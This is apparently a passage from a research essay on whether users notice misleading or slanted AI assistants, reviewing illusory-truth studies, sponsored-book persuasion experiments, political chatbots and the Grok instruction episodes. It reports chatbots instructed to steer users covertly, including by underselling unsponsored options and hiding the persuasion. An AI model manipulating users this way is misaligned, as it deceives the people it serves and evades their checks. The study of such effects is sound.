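Psychologists usually explain the effect by processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads or understands a statement. A second reading is easier than a first, and people take ease as a sign of truth. Even without repetition, they give higher truth ratings to statements in clear print or easily understood speech. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* adds that people notice a feeling of ease more readily than its cause. Ease is sometimes a good sign, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, but it feels much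 the same when it comes from having read the sentence last week.

People seem to learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. When researchers trained participants to associate ease with falsehood, the effect reversed. Relying on ease is sensible if most of what people hear is true. Someone whose assistant is right 95% of the time can reasonably believe a claim she remembers from it. But she would be wrong to believe the claim more firmly after the tenth hearing than after the first, unless she is getting separate answers from an assistant whose errors vary. An assistant that makes the same mistake every time will give ten matching answers even when it is wrong.

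In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and estimated the effect of repetition on belief at 0.39 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on whether they compared repeated statements with their own earlier ratings or with new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026). They found signs that small studies with null results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size raises an average statement's rating to about the 64th percentile of ratings for new statements. Results varied widely between studies. The average for news headlines was only 0.17, possibly because people are more wary of headlines than of trivia.

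### More repetitions and longer delays

An advertiser who repeats a slogan hundreds of times may gain little from most of the repetitions. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure but true facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked them a week later to rate these and some new facts from 1 to 6. In their second experiment, which had 57 participants, ratings rose as follows:

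| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first exposure added 0.62 points and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic and found no statistically significant gain beyond nine exposures. If the same holds for an AI assistant, it could make a claim more believable by stating it a few times, and repeating it many more times would add only a modest amount.

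The effect of a single exposure also fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had people sort trivia statements by topic, then rate the truth of some immediately and others after a day, a week or a month. On a seven-point scale, the 567 participants analysed rated repeated statements 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline across studies, but comparing studies with different methods is a weaker test than an experiment that varies only the delay.

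By Henderson and colleagues' figures, a campaign leaflet that a voter reads once would lose four-fifths of this advantage within a month. An assistant that repeats the same claim every week could keep renewing the advantage.

### Claims that people know to be false

Repetition can make a false claim more believable even to people who know the correct fact. Researchers had long assumed that the plausibility check stopped such claims, and that repetition worked only on statements people were unsure about. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues repeated false statements whose correct versions participants knew, and these statements gained credibility too. The researchers called this knowledge neglect, meaning that people had the relevant fact in memory but did not use it.

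To explain the result they compared two models. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that the ease of a repeated statement makes them answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If fluency comes first, the chance that they call a repeated false statement true is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

If knowledge comes first, it is

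(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G].

Suppose the chance of relying on fluency (F) is 20% for a repeated false statement and zero for a new one, and the chance of guessing "true" (G) is 40%. When people know nothing about the subject, K is zero and both models imply that repetition raises "true" answers from 40% to 52%. The models' predictions differ widely when people nearly always know the answer. With K at 90%, repetition raises "true" answers from 4% to 5.2% if knowledge comes first, and from 4% to 23.2% if fluency does. The second result would be alarming because a repetitive source could then sway people even on subjects they know well.

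Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted better. A recent reply, *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), disputes this because their knowledge-first model could not separate the influence of fluency from guessing. It proposes a version that also allows for people finding it harder to reject a falsehood than to confirm a truth. This version did about as well as the fluency-first model on seven existing datasets.

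The reply then reports two new experiments, with 324 participants in all, which favour the knowledge-first model. In the first, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in implausible ones by 0.17. Knowledge therefore reduced the effect without removing it. In the second, participants read a helpful fact before some of the statements, for example that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. These hints made their answers much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

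Fazio, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook argued in 2019 that the smaller effect on absurd claims is partly an artefact of measurement. They tested statements across the whole range of plausibility, including "The earth is a perfect square", and concluded that repetition raises belief in all of them, but that the change is harder to see near the bottom of the scale. For example, if repetition raised people's underlying sense of truth by 0.37 standard deviations for every statement, a claim that 50% of people accepted would rise to 64%, but one that 2% accepted would rise only to about 5%. Ye and colleagues note, however, that other studies have found no reliable effect for extremely implausible statements.

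On either account, repetition has its largest practical effect on claims that a person finds about as likely true as false, and it won't persuade many people that the earth is square. An assistant's errors on medicine or tenancy law will often seem about as likely true as false to a user with no training in either. Repetition also affects belief on contested subjects. The study of climate claims found that it made sceptical claims more believable even to people who endorse climate science. *That's just like, your opinion, man* says that Hal Arkes and colleagues had earlier tested opinions, and Hassan and Barber include opinion statements among the materials that show the effect.

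Repetition may also affect the knowledge people use to judge later claims. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes research in which people who repeatedly encountered a claim misremembered it as something they knew before the experiment. A user who makes this mistake about her assistant's claims will treat them as her own background knowledge when she judges its later answers.

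### Distrusted sources and attention to accuracy

Vigilance towards the source could also keep listeners from believing a repeated claim, as long as they remember where it came from. In 1992 Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci had people listen to statements in male and female voices and told them that the speakers of one sex were giving false information. They explained the results by proposing that recalling who made a statement takes deliberate effort and may fail, whereas the statement feels familiar without effort. A listener who forgets that a claim came from a liar may feel only that she has heard it before.

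Ye and colleagues' averages, in standard deviations, show how much the first encounter matters. They don't adjust for other differences between the studies.

| Condition at first exposure | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Reading passively | 0.47 |
| Doing an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Judging whether each statement is true | 0.10 |
| No indication of truth or falsity | 0.43 |
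| An indication that the statement is false | −0.18 |
| A general warning that some statements are false | 0.34 |
| No general warning | 0.44 |

When a repeated statement came with a specific sign that it was false, the effect reversed on average, and people trusted the statement less than a new one. An exploratory analysis suggests that corrections and information about an unreliable source work better than labels, though only a few studies tested each kind. General warnings made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for other features of the experiments. That is discouraging for the standing notice in many chat windows that the assistant can make mistakes, which is also a general warning.

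Judging a statement's accuracy at first reading does much more to stop repetition from raising belief. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) asked some participants to rate how interesting a set of statements was and others to rate how true they were. Repetition raised belief only among those who had rated interest. In *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, a digest for the British Psychological Society, Warren (2019) presents this as a reason to behave like a fact-checker. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern among 1,000 people in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*.

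This remedy has two limits. Hassan and Barber note that it worked for Brashier's participants only when they had the knowledge to judge the statement, so it does little for answers people can't check. It also seems to wear off. Ye and colleagues say that the benefit appears mainly when the second rating follows soon after the first, and disappears after about two days. This would explain why ratings in the original experiment still rose over sessions two weeks apart, even though Hasher's students judged the truth of every statement each time they saw it.

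Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with a founder of microcredit. The claim that such loans had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. More repetition made the claim itself more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. The readers' check on the speaker's motives was working as it should. An assistant is less likely to provoke this suspicion if it repeats a claim in answers to questions the user chose to ask, especially when the answers are weeks apart.

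### One voice mistaken for several

Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widely shared than it is. In six experiments published in 2007, Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues had participants read opinions from members of a group and then estimate how common the opinion was in the wider population. Participants gave higher estimates when one member expressed the opinion three times than when that member expressed it once, and the effect was close to that of hearing it from three different people. It persisted even when participants knew that every repetition came from the same person. Weaver and colleagues concluded that people judge how common an opinion is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

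Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) studied a related error, in which several people really do make the same claim but all rely on one source. Participants read news articles that agreed on a conclusion and relied either on separate primary sources or on the same one. They were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, including some who had just said that independent sources deserve more belief. In later experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues, people did give independent sources more weight when the materials made their independence clear. The error may therefore arise because readers usually can't tell which sources are independent.

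A user whose friends all consult the same assistant can mistake repetition for independent confirmation. Suppose she starts with even odds, and an answer from an assistant that is right 80% of the time raises her confidence to 80%. Three friends then repeat that answer without checking it, which should not change her confidence. If she treats all four sources as independent and equally reliable, she multiplies her odds by four each time and ends up 99.6% sure (256 to 1). Friends who use rival products also add less evidence than they seem to, because different models often make the same mistakes.

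### Repeated accounts of wrongdoing

Raunak Pillai, Fazio and Daniel Effron (2023) tested whether repetition affects moral judgement as well as beliefs about what is true or popular. They texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, during their daily lives. After 15 days, participants rated the repeated wrongdoings as less unethical than new ones. More repetitions generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made fictitious accounts seem truer, so people became more likely to believe that a company had done something wrong but less troubled by it.

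The researchers attribute the leniency largely to emotion. People judge how bad a cruel act was partly by how much it shocks them, and a fifth report shocks them less than the first. Other work suggests a similar effect. For example, Henderson and colleagues cite a finding that people may feel less unethical about sharing misinformation after reading it repeatedly.

This weakens the argument that people's values are secure because media effects are limited. That argument assumes that changing someone's values requires presenting a claim that conflicts with them, and that the plausibility check will catch the claim. In Pillai's experiment, nobody argued that harming animals was acceptable, and a participant could have firmly rejected that claim while reacting less strongly to each new case. But participants rated particular acts, not general principles, and their ratings changed only in degree.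 The experiment doesn't show that anyone came to approve of cruelty, and the headlines didn't come from an advisor with a record of good answers.

### Whether assistants repeat themselves

An assistant repeats a claim to the same user only if her questions keep leading back to it. This is more likely with subjects that come up often in her life than with one-off questions about a train or a tax form. Suppose her assistant's advice wrongly assumes that eating after eight in the evening causes weight gain. She may read this when she plans dinners, asks why her diet has stalled or asks about a snack before bed, and each reply could mention it only in passing. She is then close to the participants who rated how interesting a statement was, because she is reading for advice rather than checking whether the claim is true.

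Rewording a claim is unlikely to prevent the effect. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that repeated a statement word for word and the few that repeated only its meaning. But the claim itself has to stay the same, and language models sometimes contradict their earlier answers. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often regular users meet the same claim from the same assistant.

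When an assistant gives thousands of users the same answer, some of them pass it on, so a person can also hear it from other people. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to share statements they had encountered before, because they thought them more accurate. But the Beijing students who read foreign news passed on rather little of it to their roommates. Friends probably repeat an assistant's claims about an election or a popular diet more often than its advice about somebody's lease.

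No published experiment seems to have tested whether people believe a chatbot's claims more when it repeats them, or whether the effect differs between a chatbot they have come to trust and an unfamiliar one. Research that combines language models with the illusory truth effect has mostly used the models as subjects, which doesn't show how people respond to a repetitive assistant. Griffin and colleagues found that GPT-3 rated repeated statements as truer, much as people do. Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer models in a simulated social media feed and found a different pattern in each, including one model whose truth ratings were unaffected by repetition.

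Trust in an assistant could strengthen or weaken the effect of repetition. In Ye and colleagues' review, repetition had a larger average effect for statements that carried a sign of being true (0.70) than for statements with no sign (0.43), although the difference did not hold up in every check. A claim from a trusted assistant may resemble a statement with such a sign. But if a user believes the claim when she first hears it, repetition can add little to her belief. Repetition would then matter most for claims that she initially doubted, or that she barely noticed because they were incidental to her question.

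### A small effect beside actual truth

*Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* supports the view that vigilance holds up. In its two experiments, a statement's actual truth affected belief far more than repetition did. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.91 for actual truth and 0.17 for repetition in the first experiment, and 0.94 and 0.14 in the second. People who know something about a subject mostly separate true statements from false ones, however often they have read them.

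That advantage depends on what people already know. Henderson and colleagues chose statements that participants could not judge, and when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with similar materials, they detected no effect of actual truth on the ratings. People have little knowledge to weigh against repetition when they read such statements. Questions to an assistant are more likely to concern statements like these, since people tend to ask about things they don't know.

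Griffin and colleagues found no comparable effect of repetition on how important, interesting or cheerful a statement seemed to people, which is another point in favour of vigilance. If that holds more widely, an assistant that keeps mentioning economic growth could make its claims about growth more believable without making the user care more about growth. Pillai's findings on wrongdoing are a reason for caution, because repetition changed an evaluation as well as a belief.

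The effect is also too small to overturn most firm convictions by itself. A shift of about a third of a standard deviation matters mainly to someone who is nearly undecided. It may determine which of two treatments she tries or which side of an unfamiliar dispute she finds more convincing. She could reduce the effect by asking whether each claim is true when she first reads it. But if the assistant has usually been right, she has less reason to ask, and she may not know enough to answer on the subjects where she most needs its help.

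## Whether users notice a slanted assistant, and how far it moves them

A slanted assistant is one whose answers systematically favour one product, side or view. The motive check should catch this kind of assistant, which differs from one that misleads people by accident because it repeats an error from its training data. A user who suspected that her assistant was selling something could discount its advice as she would a salesman's. Experiments can test whether users do this, because the researchers know which way the assistant leans and can ask users what they noticed.

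### Why users might not become suspicious

People judge strangers partly by qualities that take effort. Someone who explains pension law fluently has usually studied it, and someone who patiently answers a tenth question usually cares about the listener. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that AI assistants have these qualities without the effort that makes them informative in people. He calls them "honest non-signals". They are honest because the assistant really is fluent and helpful. They are non-signals because they are little evidence of whether to trust it, since a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

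People have learned to ignore other displays that take little effort, such as an advertiser's claim that his product is the best. Maynard thinks an assistant's answers are harder to discount because they look as if they took work, respond to the user's own question and come from something with no visible stake in what she does. He also draws on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research that people become critical once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. A user who thinks she is getting help may never recognise such an attempt.

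When an assistant is slanted, its lack of a visible stake is misleading, because the company that runs it might earn a commission even though the model doesn't. Maynard acknowledges that such companies can have their own interests, but he leaves deliberate manipulation out of his analysis. His argument may apply even more strongly to such manipulation, since a user who sees no motive in the software has to remember to look for one in the company.

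Kubsch makes a similar argument in reply to Mercier. He agrees that people are hard for other people to deceive, because a human speaker has a reputation to lose and interests that listeners can weigh. Developers train models to produce answers that users like, so the answers sound like a trustworthy speaker's even though the model has no reputation to lose. On his account, people still check what they are told as they always did, but the cues they rely on no longer indicate reliability. He adds that readers who can't identify a speaker tend to imagine one from the tone and vocabulary. A reader who thinks of science as technical and settled may imagine an expert she has no standing to question, while a reader from a community that scientists have mistreated may imagine someone to distrust and reject a correct answer.

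Kubsch probably understates how much a regular user knows about the source. Such a user knows which company runs the assistant and has seen hundreds of its answers. But those answers are mostly evidence of its accuracy, and an assistant could be right about train times, recipes and tax forms for a year and still steer the user towards one brand of running shoe.

Both arguments are hypotheses. Maynard says his still needs direct tests, and Kubsch says nobody has measured vigilance as a disposition and tested it against AI that is confidently wrong. People might also adapt. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier described how a foetus, which has no honest way to show how much food it needs, produces large amounts of hormones to get more. The mother's body produces hormones to resist, and she ends up giving about the same amount. If listeners generally learn to ignore signals that carry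 no information, users should eventually stop being impressed by fluent prose. But they need feedback to learn this. Kubsch cites research in which people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted, and a slanted recommendation seldom produces a visible error.

Maynard also expects vigilance to hold up under conditions such as explicit warnings, important decisions, expertise, repeated visible errors and the chance to compare the AI's answer with other sources. The experiments tested some of these, with mixed results.

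### Steering people towards a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, and didn't tell most participants they had done so. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it recommended five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

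One chat group used a chatbot that put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. A second group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A third group faced the same persuasion, but read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. The last group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice. Participants then said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who had perceived any named the books they thought the system favoured.

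| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Sponsored share of the books they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

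The last column covers only people who reported bias. Somebody choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the chat format made little difference unless the model tried to persuade. All five models had similar effects. In the persuasion group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias, so at least 38.9% chose one and reported no bias.

Some people report bias on very little evidence. When the chatbot only changed the order of the books, 10.7% of participants still said that they had noticed steering, and they were not much good at naming the books. We can allow for this with Kubsch's notion of sensitivity, which signal detection theory measures as

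d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of people who report bias when the chatbot persuades, F is the share who report it when the chatbot only reorders the books, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity is 0.48 for open persuasion, 0.99 with the warning and label, and 0.19 for concealed persuasion. On the usual assumptions, a person with a sensitivity of 0.48 who saw one persuasive session and one session with only reordering could pick out the persuasive one 63% of the time. A person with a sensitivity of 0.19 could do so 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

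In the labelled group, 40% reported bias, but probably more knew about the promotion, since everyone had read the warning. Some may have thought that a promotion the chatbot disclosed did not count as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's recommendations.

The models persuaded people partly by underselling unsponsored books. In the open persuasion group, they attached caveats or discouraging remarks to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this unequal treatment, but the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, so other differences between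 conversations may explain part of the link. Outright false claims were rare, and the plausibility check offers little protection against a lukewarm description of a good novel, because the description contains nothing false.

### Why a warning may change little

A user can suspect a slant and still be right to follow the advice. Suppose an honest assistant would find the book she would like best, out of five, 60% of the time, and she would find it 40% of the time from the descriptions alone. A sponsored pick is her favourite only 20% of the time, as chance would have it. If s is the probability, as she sees it, that the assistant is slanted, its recommendation is right with probability

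0.6 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s.

This stays above 40% until s reaches 50%. Up to that point, her motive check can work perfectly well without changing what she chooses.

A "Sponsored" label should remove the doubt, because she then knows that somebody selected this book for a reason other than her taste. She should then rely on her own 40%. Yet the warning and label lowered the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a fall of up to 15 points. Perhaps participants could not do much better on their own, since the chatbot that promoted the sponsored book had also written the descriptions of its rivals, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online.

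Participants may also have had little reason to resist. All five books matched what they had asked for and came from lists of readers' favourites, so a sponsored book was probably about as good as the others. People in every group were similarly confident that their book suited them. Mercier explains toothpaste advertising in a similar way, arguing that shoppers follow a small nudge because they lose nothing by doing so. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice between similarly good options, but it gives much less reason to expect that a chatbot could do the same when someone is choosing a mortgage.

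Salvi and colleagues believe that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people in the persuasion groups were as willing as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so most participants evidently didn't care much which book they had chosen.

The concealed version offers some evidence that vigilance limits persuasion. To avoid notice, the models gave fewer one-sided caveats and tailored their praise less to the individual, and the share of sponsored choices fell from 61% to 41%. A company that fears detection may therefore have to accept a weaker slant. But the weaker slant still had a large effect in this experiment, and hardly more people reported it than reported bias when the chatbot did not persuade at all.

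### Seeing both answers side by side

People recognise a slant much better when they have an unslanted answer to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply, and said whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. The researchers did not tell them that every pair contained a manipulative reply.

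In one scenario, a user asked which colour of light would help them sleep, and the chatbot's manipulative reply also recommended specific lamps and listed their prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised this as manipulation. In another, the chatbot gave a politically slanted answer about an election, and many participants doubted that it was neutral. One objected that guiding people towards an ideology in this way was manipulation.

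While 91% of participants spotted the lamps, only 22% of Salvi and colleagues' open persuasion group reported bias. The participants who saw the lamps knew from the interviewers' question what to look for, and they could compare the chatbot's reply with a neutral one. The lamps were also out of place, because the user had asked about light, not products. The book buyers had asked for recommendations, so promotion looked like the service they wanted.

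One participant read a reply that praised a user for giving up their medication and found it heart-warming. She felt deceived by it only after reading the neutral reply, which advised the user to speak to a doctor. An ordinary user sees only one reply, and so lacks the comparison that changed her view.

The study gives two inconsistent figures for how often participants recognised manipulative replies, 310 of 374 (83%) and an average of about 7.5 out of 11 (68%). The interviewers explained the type of manipulation to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only after the explanation. Even the lower figure probably overstates what people would notice in daily use.

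Participants who recognised the manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases. Only one of the 31 who recognised the lamp promotion preferred the reply containing it, but seven of the 27 whom Shi and colleagues count as recognising the political slant preferred the slanted answer. Another participant, who disliked that answer, said that someone on the favoured side would be happy to believe it and tell other people. Users may examine motives less closely when they agree with a slant, and the plausibility check won't help then because the answer fits what they already think.

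### Writing assistants and political chatbots

Experiments on political and social questions measure whether a slant changes opinions as well as choices. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggested text from a version of GPT-3 set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely as people without suggestions to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey after the task leaned the same way. People noticed the slant more often when they disagreed with it, but even then most considered the suggestions balanced.

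Somebody in a hurry may accept a suggestion without agreeing with it, so the posts alone are weak evidence of persuasion. The survey answers are better evidence, though people tend to adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. If that explains the result, the assistant changed minds partly by getting people to argue for the view it favored. The motive check would then offer little protection, because the user remembers the argument as her own.

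Sterling Williams-Ceci, working with Jakesch and others, repeated the experiment with 2,582 people and more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence on them. The information in the suggestions could not fully explain the effect. Warning some participants about possible bias before they wrote did not reduce the influence, nor did telling others about it afterwards.

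That result counts against Maynard's expectation that people will be more vigilant after a warning, or at least against the idea that greater vigilance will protect them. It is also consistent with the label's small effect in the book experiment. A writer who is warned that some suggestions may be biased still has to work out which ones are, and what she would have written without them.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested chatbots on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants talked to a chatbot that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or took no side. In one task they gave their opinion on little-known policies, and in another they played a mayor dividing a city's money between services such as schools and policing. Those who talked to a biased chatbot moved towards its positions in both tasks, even when the bias went against their own party, and many did not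 recognise that the chatbot was biased.

Participants had few earlier opinions about the little-known policies and often couldn't tell which position their party held, so they had little to check the assistant's claims against. Voters in a primary are in a similar position because they can't simply follow a party. Dividing a budget draws more on a person's priorities, so the shift on that task is harder for a defender of vigilance to dismiss, though the result didn't affect anyone's taxes.

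Fisher found that participants who said they knew more about AI were swayed somewhat less. Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between self-rated knowledge of AI and recognition of manipulation. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust their own ability to spot errors and are better at finding reasons for what they have come to believe. Fisher's result is weak evidence against this, but neither study followed heavy users over time, which a proper test would require.

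### Moral judgements and real money

In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans and asked them to make a moral judgement about a similar case. Some participants decided whether to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, and others whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

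Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, and telling them it came from a chatbot made no significant difference. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. The two versions of the advice could not have produced such different judgements if nearly all of these participants had been right, though many may have been, because the advice probably agreed with what some already thought.

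This is some evidence that people fail to notice influence on their moral views, but not strong evidence that their values are easy to change. Many people feel torn about trolley problems, so a short argument can sway them either way. A participant who approved of diverting the trolley may have valued human life as much as before. The experiment also measured each judgement only once, straight after the advice.

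A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues provides evidence about behaviour. It found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donors give up money, so the donation result avoids an objection Mercier can fairly make to most persuasion experiments, that people lose nothing by changing an opinion in front of a chatbot. The comparison with canvassers also matters because he cites doorstep conversations as one of the few methods that produce a discernible change in attitudes.

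A donation is still a single act, and people can give to a cause without changing their values, since most already think helping others is good. The result shows how well AI can persuade when someone sets it that task, but not how often people notice a slant in an assistant they consult for help.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments were finished within a day. Salvi and colleagues studied one shopping session, and the experiments on writing, political chatbots and moral advice measured opinions just after the task. The main exceptions are experiments with open attempts at persuasion. About 40% of the political shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments remained after a month. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that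 the reduction lasted at least two months.

Costello's result also supports the view that people respond to good arguments, because the AI presented evidence against theories that were mostly false. A slanted assistant would often have worse arguments. Still, the result shows that one conversation with a machine can have a lasting effect on a belief people had held for some time.

We can't predict the effect of repeated conversations from a single follow-up. Suppose one conversation a month moves a user's opinion by two points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the shift is left a month later. If that remainder is permanent, she will have moved 9.6 points a month after her twelfth conversation (12 × 0.8). If the shift instead keeps shrinking by 60% every month, she will have moved only 1.3 points, and further conversations will hardly increase that total. An experiment with one follow-up after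 a month couldn't distinguish between these two patterns. Both calculations assume that every conversation moves her by the same amount, but a user might run out of new arguments to hear or start to notice the slant.

### Whether exposure restrains companies

Users don't have to notice a slant themselves if somebody else exposes it and the company suffers. Mercier's view that reputation keeps sources honest depends on this happening, and the history of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a test of whether it does.

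In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company attributed this to an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted posts and apologised.

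These episodes partly support Mercier. People found each problem quickly, journalists reported it, and the company reversed course. But the slant was crude. Anyone could see that a question about baseball should not produce an answer about South Africa, and a screenshot was enough to prove it.

A slower change was harder to find. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions, and reported in September 2025 that by July its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. Musk had publicly complained about some of the earlier answers. Someone who asked one of those questions in July saw only one reply and had no way to know it would have been different in May. The newspaper could compare them because xAI had published the instructions, which it started doing only after the May scandal.

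Users' complaints are unlikely to reveal a subtle slant. If the rates from the book experiment held for a million users, about 107,000 would report bias when an assistant merely reordered its recommendations, and 146,000 when it secretly tried to persuade them. Anyone who could compare the two totals would easily see the difference, but nobody reading the complaints one at a time could tell which kind of assistant they were about. The company could also reply that some people always suspect bias.

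It is also unclear how much a company loses when the public finds out about a slant. A few days after Grok's posts about Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, though the company may have lost other customers. A slant hurts a company's reputation only among customers who dislike it, and some people prefer a chatbot that leans their way, as some viewers prefer a partisan news channel.

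The book experiment gives limited evidence of how individuals react to learning about sponsorship. After participants had decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the three persuasion groups, about 16% of those who had kept their book now took the money, compared with about 8% in the search group. Some people objected to the manipulation, but most still kept the book. Participants were judging a book they had already chosen, and they might have been less forgiving if asked whether they would use the chatbot again.

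Reputation should therefore work best against a slant that is obvious or that outsiders can test for with a standard list of questions, such as a slant on elections or famous brands. A tendency to favour one kind of treatment, or to advise people to leave their partners, would be harder to find because the right answer varies from person to person, which leaves outsiders without a standard set of answers to compare against.

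### Many conversations with someone trusted

In Mercier's account, attitudes to same-sex marriage changed through years of talk with relatives, friends and colleagues. This gives a more basic reason to think that AI will not change people's values. Assistants can hold any number of conversations, but it is less certain that these resemble the ones Mercier describes.

Talking with an assistant is in some ways like talking with a person who might change one's moral views, because the user can argue back and may have good reason to trust the assistant's knowledge. But a man who comes to accept same-sex marriage because his niece is gay has learned something about her life, and he keeps seeing her at family dinners. He may change his mind partly because he loves her and doesn't want to lose her. An assistant can describe such a life, but it isn't part of his family, and he can disagree with it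 without social consequences. If moral change depends mainly on relationships like the one with his niece, a slanted assistant should have much less effect than one would expect from the number of conversations.

A slanted assistant does have one advantage over relatives and friends, who usually disagree with each other. A person with a religious aunt and a radical brother hears both sides, which partly cancel out. An assistant with a consistent slant would push all its users the same way, so even a small average effect could change public opinion measurably. It could also influence the aunt and the brother, and through them the conversations that Mercier thinks matter most.

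Existing studies show that people often miss an assistant's slant and that it can move their choices and opinions within minutes, mostly on matters where they had weak preferences or little knowledge. The studies don't yet show that a slant can change a conviction someone has lived by for years. No experiment has measured people's values before and after months of using a slanted assistant.

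## How the conditions combine, and what restores checking

A user who has lost one way of checking the assistant usually still has others. The four conditions are more serious together because each can remove a way of catching errors that the others leave intact. The assistant's record then looks better than it is, which gives the user more reason to rely on the assistant.

### How errors stay hidden

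Suppose a user can discover an error by checking the answer, by seeing the consequences of acting on it, or by hearing someone contradict it. Let k, s and r be the chances that each of these reveals the error. If they are independent, the chance that she discovers it is

1 − (1 − k) × (1 − s) × (1 − r).

With invented numbers, a new user checks half her answers and her checks catch 80% of errors, so k is 40%. Consequences reveal 20% of errors and other people reveal 25%. The conditions then accumulate:

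| Stage | k | s | r | Errors she discovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 40% | 20% | 25% | 64% |
| A good record leads her to stop checking | 0% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
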